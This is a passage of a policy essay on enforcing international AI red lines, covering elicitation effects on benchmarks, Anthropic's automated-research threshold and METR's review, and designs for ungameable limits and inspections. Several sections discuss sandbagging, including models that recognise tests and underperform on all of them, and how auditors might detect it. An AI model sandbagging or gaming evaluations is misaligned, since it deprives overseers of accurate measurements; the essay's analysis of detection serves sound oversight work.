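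A new protocol, signed in June 1990, made such measurements routine. For any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, the other side could use the cable method at the site and record the explosion at three seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock. The treaty came into force that December, more than sixteen years after it was signed and seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

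### How much effort a test should include

Elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do, is the equivalent of geology in an AI test. More of it can raise the score without changing the model, and the two sides can disagree about how much to allow for it. Late in 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching the software through which models worked on programming tasks changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Early in 2026, Anthropic varied only the memory and processing power available to the programs a model ran, and found a 6-point gap in scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

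The number of attempts can matter even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved nearly every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten scores 10 per cent with one attempt and 96 per cent with 30. The rival could argue that a score should describe what the model normally does. The other state could reply that a hacker can keep trying until something works, which is the better argument if the red line is meant to prevent successful attacks.

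An agreement could fix the number of attempts, the software and the time allowed. But a model that stayed under the limit in those conditions could later exceed it with better tools. The rival would say that it had kept to the agreed test, and the other state would reply that the test no longer measured the danger. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk, by contrast, stayed the same from one nuclear test to the next, so a correction for it remained valid.

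### Sixteen answers at Anthropic

Evaluators can account for future tools by asking experts how much those tools would help. Anthropic did this when it assessed Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for AI research. Anthropic's safety policy at the time had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company asked 16 employees whether better tools and supporting software could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

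Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five. It had reason to check, because some of them had given other answers that fit poorly with their first ones, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. It reported that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold as defined.

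In its original review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, since one of the five employees surveyed had never directly answered the question as intended. In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR dropped this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct its account, but kept several others. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought there was a 40 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as one who thought there was almost none. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it would help to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

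Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so the checking could lower the count but not raise it. If two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, Anthropic would not have found out. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to believe that the company had put strong pressure on anyone. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it considered the survey inadequate and relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use.

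METR, an outside reviewer, also objected to the threshold itself. It argued that progress might accelerate dramatically without full automation if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. On this view, a developer could stay below the line and still be dangerous. A rival accused of crossing a line may instead argue that the measure exaggerates the danger.

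### Less than a factor of two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research, which now mainly concerns the pace of progress, among the changes since the previous report. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years of progress at the baseline rate within one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

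This is a company's voluntary rule, and no foreign government is threatening to enforce it. But it is the closest existing equivalent to a red line on the speed-up of AI research. The first attempts to apply it led to a disagreement over a difference of a few hundredths.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but then added that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown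 calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

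METR published this review on 5 November together with a broader assessment. Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) show that the result depended on which data METR used and how it analysed them.

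| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A government could cite 2.9 if it wanted to find a violation, or 1.1 if it wanted to avoid a confrontation. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

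The baseline is just as easy to dispute. If a laboratory used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gains 20, its pace has doubled. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 12.5, its pace has increased by a factor of only 1.6. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have had such a slow period before late 2025.

People outside the company could also reach a different conclusion because they saw different models. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reports that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a faster trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent results showed no recent speed-up as of August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that adding unreleased models makes this view untenable and raises the estimate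 from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If a red line applied only to released models, the rival could cite the public trend while its laboratories used more capable models.

The choice of what to count as a speed-up matters more than any of these adjustments. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how this could be consistent with models' abilities improving only twice as fast. Those abilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes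 nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. On these assumptions, the same laboratory has accelerated by a factor of ten, three or two, depending on whether the red line applies to labour, methods or the models' abilities.

AI's share of the gain is similarly uncertain. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. A rule that counted only that contribution would put Anthropic below two, but Anthropic's actual policy counts the whole increase, provided that AI is responsible for a substantial part of it.

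Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later the company announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, it had said that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns only Mythos 5.2, while the second is a forecast about the company's research as a whole.

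One good reason to count expected progress is that benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic has admitted that it previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. A red line that required observed progress could therefore be triggered too late. But one that included expected progress would allow a state to attack over a forecast, and the rival could reply that it had not yet done anything. A state facing sabotage would also have reason to predict slow progress, unlike a company selling shares, which has reason to warn investors about a risk early.

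Outsiders cannot check this forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa also quotes McCandlish as saying that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

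A state would have a stronger version of the same excuse, because the inspectors asking for its research records would work for or report to its main competitor. It could offer a summary and withhold the details, as Anthropic did with the public. The threatening state would then have to either accept the summary or treat the secrecy as evidence of a violation.

### Calibrating the testers

The joint explosions of 1988 helped because both sides could measure the same event in two ways. The cable gave the yield and the seismographs gave the magnitude, so scientists could work out the correction for Semipalatinsk. Neither state can check an AI score against a more direct measurement of ability, because AI has no equivalent of the kiloton. A point on a capability index comes from a statistical model of benchmark results, and METR's factor of two comes from comparing such points over time.

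Joint testing could settle one of the rival's objections, that the inspectors used unusual effort. American and Chinese teams could each test the same published models, such as GLM-5.3, on the same tasks with their own tools, and neither would have to reveal a secret model. Suppose the American team gets scores of 40, 55 and 70 per cent from three models and the Chinese team gets 34, 49 and 64. The American methods add 6 points each time, and the two governments could allow for that in a dispute over a fourth model. If the gaps were 2, 6 and 15 points instead, no single correction would work, and the governments would have to agree on one set of tools.

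The teams would also need to repeat the exercise as models and tools improved. Even a stable correction from published models might not apply to a secret model with a different design, or to one that deliberately underperformed. The teams could also agree on every score and still disagree about whether the tasks represented a military danger. For hacking, both teams could use the same model against a replica of a real network and check whether higher scores went with more successful attacks. That would be closer to the cable in the ground, although each state would probably keep its best techniques and most sensitive networks out of the experiment.

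Research speed would be harder to calibrate. The two states could give matched groups of researchers the same small projects, with and without AI, and measure the difference in time. But as Cotra's calculation shows, a large gain for individual researchers may lead to a much smaller gain in the models they build, and measuring the gain in the models would require access to a whole laboratory. METR had eleven weeks of such access at a cooperative company and still considered factors from 1.3 to 3 credible.

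IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments could start small, with tests on published models. They would do better to run these tests before either accused the other of a violation, because a government that has made an accusation has a reason to defend its original correction, as the Reagan administration did.

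## Answering a rival that keeps to the letter, and lines that are harder to game

In the opening example, a rival stays at 148 under a limit of 150 while it builds a specialised hacking system and runs 100,000 copies of its model on AI research. The state that drew the line can accept this, redraw the line to cover it, or attack even though the rival has broken no rule. The state's choice affects whether the rival has any reason to obey in future.

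A rival obeys if crossing the line makes an attack sufficiently more likely. Let *p*₁ be the chance of an attack if it crosses and *p*₀ the chance if it obeys. If an attack costs the rival *L* and crossing gains it *G*, it obeys when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *G*.

In the version of the two-ability model where hacking skill could exceed the score by at most 30 points, a line at 40 reduced the rival's strategic value by 20 points, so *G* is 20. Suppose the rival would lose 50 points in an attack and expects a 60 per cent chance of one if it crosses the line. If it is safe from attack when it obeys, crossing brings an expected loss of 30 points for a gain of 20, so the rival stays below the line.

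If the state attacks a rival that has obeyed the line, that rival may then put *p*₀ at 30 per cent. Crossing would then add only 15 points to its expected loss, so it would do better by crossing. The attack may still be worthwhile if the hacking system is an immediate danger, but the state can't rely on the line afterwards.

Redrawing the line raises *G*, though it doesn't punish obedience directly. If the line moved from 40 to 20, the rival would lose 48 points in all, so a threat strong enough to enforce the old line would fail to enforce the new one. A rival that expects a revision also has reason to hide whatever might prompt it, or to finish the work before the line moves.

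Acceptance keeps *p*₀ at zero, and the rival goes on obeying a limit that constrains it very little. Acceptance makes more sense if the threatening state can make itself harder to hurt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States invest in intelligence, in keeping up with its rivals and above all in withstanding AI-related attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* to propose a similar strategy of making the AI industry more resilient. Better network defences would reduce the value of the rival's hacking system without anyone having to prove a violation, but they would do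 little about 100,000 copies speeding up its research.

Covert sabotage is a middle course between accepting a rival's AI project and openly attacking it. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both down. Sabotage did not halt AI development in any of these exercises, though the sample was small.

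### Whether the line should be vague

A rival cannot stop just short of a line if it doesn't know where the line is. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM against the complaint that it lacks clear thresholds. They repeat Hendrycks's example of fully automated AI research and agree that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. But they argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines announced in advance, because states can begin with a deliberately ambiguous line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks fail, they say, a limited early attack can show the rival that it has gone too far.

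They compare this with the law, which often requires people to behave reasonably without defining the term. They say tax law avoids such standards and is particularly fragile. The comparison suits red lines well, since much tax avoidance obeys the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Some countries have responded by adding a vague standard to their exact rules. Since 2013, for example, Britain has had a general anti-abuse rule that lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. A British taxpayer can appeal to a tribunal, but a state whose datacentre is sabotaged has no equivalent.

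Keeping the limit vague restrains a rival more if the threatened response is severe, but less if it is mild. Suppose that each point of score is worth one unit to the rival, which could reach 160. If it knows that the limit is 150 and that crossing it will bring an attack that causes a loss of 15 units, it stops at 150. If it instead thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 160, each point above 140 adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an attack. The rival then gains one unit per point and loses 0.75 of a unit on average, so it goes all the way to 160. If the attack would cause a loss of 50 units, the rival would lose 2.5 units on average for each point above 140, so it would stop there.

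Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that NATO countries have not said exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet flying nearby. Both cases involve an identifiable event, such as a blackout or a jet entering foreign airspace, and the uncertainty is about how serious it must be to bring a response. There is no such event when a model's score rises. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have objected that MAIM offers no obvious threshold for an attack, and that each side's anxious watch on the other could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

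Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer about visibility, but a vague line adds to the uncertainty, because a rival that wants to obey it cannot tell how. A vague line also makes intelligence analysts' work harder. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that they would have to follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, as well as researchers and energy supplies, because chips and datacentres alone can mislead. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed less computing power than they expected. Without an agreed threshold for any of these signs, analysts will often find at least one that looks alarming.

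Secrecy also conflicts with communication. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim may struggle to identify who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter regardless of who carries it out. But an unexplained failure in a training run communicates a red line poorly, since the rival may not learn which activity provoked the attack, or even that there was one. An attack meant to clarify the line has to come with an explanation, which makes retaliation more likely.

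Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims and gives a personal probability for each. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent). The second is that, if so, China would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that, if both hold, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Together, these give a probability of about 25 per cent that all three claims hold. Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would attack include the lack of clear lines, China's fear of escalation and its hope of catching up.

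*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, some of whom see the same dilemma. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Another described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. For example, companies could be required to report how far they have automated AI research. Such reports would not limit a rival, but they would give a state better grounds for deciding when to worry.

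A state could also set a precise red line in private and describe it only vaguely in public. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach to the related problem of deterring theft and sabotage of American AI. Officials would have a detailed, largely classified policy and issue a short, deliberately less specific public statement. A private list of indicators for a rival's AI programme would make it harder for officials to change their standard during a crisis. But if the rival's spies obtained the list, the rival would have an exact line to game.

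### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The most detailed recent attempt to design rules that resist gaming is aimed at companies. The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to pace AI progress. The paper sets out four ways for the American government to slow its own developers. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving models. The next would require companies to use at least, say, 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

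The government would adjust these shares according to a measure of capability. The group suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, possibly focused on risky abilities such as automated AI research, and with some benchmarks that developers cannot see. A company whose models improved too quickly would lose some of its research budget. Gaining one more point would therefore matter less than it does under a red line, where a single point could trigger an attack.

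The group still expects companies to try to game the index, for example by making their models underperform on tests of AI research (sandbagging). It thinks two methods would probably detect this. Auditors could train a model on AI research tasks before testing it, and automated auditors could read all of the company's AI research for signs that somebody had trained a model to sandbag. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing games, training was better at restoring hidden ability than at exposing sandbagging. Reading the company's research might catch sandbagging that training misses, because the auditors would be looking for evidence of the deception itself, but they would find none if a model sandbagged without having been trained to.

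The rule on safety research relies on incentives more than detection. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the group would have companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety research share for ordinary development would pay the whole cost and hand the benefits to its competitors. Outside customers could use their share of the computing power to generate training data and sell it back to the company, so the group would forbid companies to buy such data or to train on their customers' activity.

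An alternative rule, based on a model's age instead of its score, would let companies use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A developer could not get around this rule by making a model do badly on a test, because that would not change the model's age. The rule also tightens automatically as progress speeds up. If the best models gain 16 points a year, the newest permitted research model is 12 points behind, and if they gain 32 points a year, it is 24 behind. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development could support the rule because they would expect companies to lose little by following it.

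Companies could still argue about what counts as AI research, or keep retraining an old model and claim it was the same model. Auditors would have to examine what each model was doing. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

In principle, the group would prefer to cap risk itself. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking power from people. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. In the group's example, this would reduce the total risk from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. If three companies each ran a risk of exactly 1 per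 cent a month, the total would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months, because 0.99<sup>51</sup> is about 0.6. The group admits that this is an enormous risk to allow.

A cap on risk would make substitution less rewarding, because a specialised hacking system or 100,000 extra copies would count to the extent that they added to the danger. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer but slower design. But nobody can measure the risk directly, so a panel would have to apply what is in effect a vague standard, and the cap's value would depend on the panel's independence. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on the assessors, and warns that a badly run version could displace measures that are harder to game. Corruption would also be harder to prove than under a rule on computing power, where a false report can be checked against records.

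### When a state is the developer

A government can fine its own companies, protect their whistleblowers and put auditors in their offices, but a rival state would have to consent to auditors, and it controls the courts that would try its whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project thinks its proposals could work internationally, but that the two governments would take longer to agree on auditors and might have to give them more access.

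Technical checks on a state would also have to be stronger than those on American companies. The group thinks auditors are enough inside American companies because the companies are unlikely to tamper physically with their own datacentres. A state might do so, or might tamper with equipment before it is installed, so the group wants checks built into hardware, such as devices that record the traffic between machines. Inspectors would also need to account for chips outside the agreement ("dark compute"). Even the simple pause would be more drastic, because without preparation each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

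The nine-month rule also loses some of its advantage between states. Outsiders can roughly date a commercial model from its release, but a military laboratory may never release its models, so inspectors would need training records to date them. An American company that publishes its methods gives up an advantage over other American companies, but a government that did so would be helping a strategic rival. The group still favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement, partly because that would make compliance easier to verify.

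One major advantage of international limits is that they could last longer than a unilateral pause. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States paused alone, whereas a joint agreement might last for years or decades. The two states could use that time to test and correct their rules. But they could also use it to accumulate spare computing power, which makes a breakout faster in Gan's model.

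### What each design leaves open

| Design | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks | Tuning a model around one test | Specialised systems, extra copies, sandbagging |
| Secret or changing tests | Training a model to fail particular tasks | General sandbagging, disputes over unseen tasks |
| Several lines, any one of which triggers a response | Shifting effort among the listed abilities | Unlisted abilities |
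| Joint limits on compute and capability | Running more copies, gaining from better methods | Specialised systems below both limits |
| Scheduled revision | Growing under an outdated limit | Vetoes, a rush before each revision |
| Inspectors with access to staff and internal models | Weak elicitation, submitting a weaker model | Undeclared sites |
| Limits on chips or datacentres | Sandbagging, choosing an ability that no test covers | Better methods, small hidden sites |

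A broad index can conceal a sharp rise in one ability. In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, raising the hacking score from 50 to 90 raises the average by one point. Secret tests prevent a developer from preparing for particular tasks, but the tasks will not stay secret if they run on the rival's machines. The rival also has a reason to contest a result it cannot check. Testers could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks beforehand and release the tasks later, so that the rival could confirm that nobody had altered them, but the next test would then need new tasks.

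Separate lines on separate abilities deal with substitution more directly. In the version of the two-ability model with independent abilities, a rival under a line at *a* = 40 had a strategic value of 97.3. Adding a second line at *b* = 80, the level the rival would have chosen without any limits, reduces this to 88. But the second line also frees 2,000 units of the rival's budget, which it can spend on a third ability if the state has not limited that ability too.

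The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the same idea within a single definition. A cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds either the processing power of 16 H100 chips or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20 has much less processing power than an H100 but more memory, at 96 gigabytes. Under a limit on processing power alone, a state could keep a cluster of 106 H20s unmonitored, but the memory limit reduces that to 13.

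Joint limits on compute and capability would use a ceiling on scores to catch gains from better methods and a limit on total computing power to restrict the number of copies. Knowing a model's training compute would also help inspectors detect sandbagging, because they could examine more closely any model that scores far below others trained with similar resources. But efficiency varies so much between developers that this comparison would reveal only large discrepancies.

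Whether a loophole can be closed depends on who can block the revision. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. This is far quicker than the eight years the naval powers took to count small carriers, but a state that benefits from a loophole can veto the change and regain the loophole after a month. The two states could instead agree that the compute cap falls to a third of its level every year unless both decide otherwise. A state would then need its rival's consent to keep the loophole. But if methods improved tenfold a year, the best permitted training run would still become more than three times as effective each year.

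Inspectors inside laboratories could deal with several kinds of gaming at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that a developer might also understate a model's dangerous abilities by erasing relevant knowledge or giving outside testers a version trained to refuse. It suggests research into audit trails to show that the tested model is the one in use. The draft treaty would let the technical body obtain copies of a model during and after monitored training, and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

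It would also use interviews, on the grounds that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. If there were 20,000 and inspectors interviewed 1,000 at random each year, they would have a 92 per cent chance of meeting at least one member of a secret project of 50. That person might lie, and the state would try to keep such people off the list. Access also carries a risk for the inspected state. Arnold notes that monitoring a rival's progress is close to stealing its secrets. The treaty forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they would still remember what they had learned.

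Limits on chips and datacentres don't rely on tests of ability. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider new chips relatively easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors and only three make the high-speed memory they need. Finding chips that a state has already hidden is much harder. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has distinctive cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

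A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. A state that prefers this kind of line therefore has reason to draw it before many more chips become untraceable. Barnett and Scher explain the benefit in terms of breakout time, the time a state needs to move secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Fewer chips mean a longer breakout time, which gives the other side longer to notice and respond. However, the limits also hold back medicine, science and ordinary business.

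### The cost of more tests

Adding tests closes gaps that a rival could exploit, but every test sometimes gives a false alarm. Suppose a state uses ten independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and responds if any of them indicates a violation. A rival that complies will pass all ten about 60 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. If the state repeats the tests every three months, that chance rises to about 87 per cent over a year.

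Requiring tests to agree prevents most false alarms but means more violations go undetected. If three independent tests each detect a violation 80 per cent of the time and all three must agree, detection falls to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 per cent. The table compares several rules. Its last column shows how much crossing the line adds to the rival's expected loss, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*, assuming that every alarm leads to an attack in which the rival loses 50 points.

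| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Violations detected | Extra expected loss from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 80% | 37.5 |
| Any of ten tests, only one of which covers the violation | 40% | 87% | 23.6 |
| Any of three tests that all cover it | 14% | 99% | 42.5 |
| Two of the three | 0.7% | 90% | 44.4 |
| All three | 0.01% | 51% | 25.6 |

Ten tests catch slightly more violations than one, but they give the rival less reason to obey, because it may well be attacked even if it does. The two-out-of-three rule does best as long as all three tests cover what the rival is doing. If the rival shifts its effort to an ability that only one of them measures, the rule catches it about 8 per cent of the time. To cover ten abilities, a state would need 30 tests, three for each. If it raised an alarm whenever two of the three tests for any one ability found a violation, the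 false alarm rate would be about 7 per cent, and the state would still catch about 90 per cent of violations.

Thirty independent tests would be very hard to produce. Tests often share software, staff and assumptions, so they tend to make errors together. If ten tests always gave the same answer, the false alarm rate would be 5 per cent instead of 40, but nine of them would be useless. Correlation is more dangerous when officials treat agreement as proof. Three independent tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, should all give a false alarm in the same round about once in 8,000 rounds. If a shared fault made them give the same answer in half the rounds, all three would give a false alarm about once in 40 rounds. Tests can also miss the same violation, since a model that recognises tests may underperform on all of them.

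False alarms matter most when the response is irreversible. If officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival has crossed the line, an alarm under the ten-test rule raises that chance only to about 19 per cent, so about four out of five alarms are false. An alarm under the two-out-of-three rule raises it to 93 per cent. A company that loses research time to a false alarm can appeal and get it back, but a state that is wrongly attacked may retaliate, and it has learned that obeying the limit does not protect it.

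A 19 per cent chance may still justify a mild response, such as requesting a new test or an inspection. Barnett and Scher recommend that the possible responses rise in severity without large jumps, and that each side know which violations lead to escalation and how to reverse it. A state could therefore use a wide range of tests to decide when to look more closely, and require agreement between new tests before it did anything harmful. The rival could keep working during these checks, though. If it needed six months to turn a violation into a decisive advantage, and the first test, the retest and the inspection took two months each, the state would get its answer too late to act on it.
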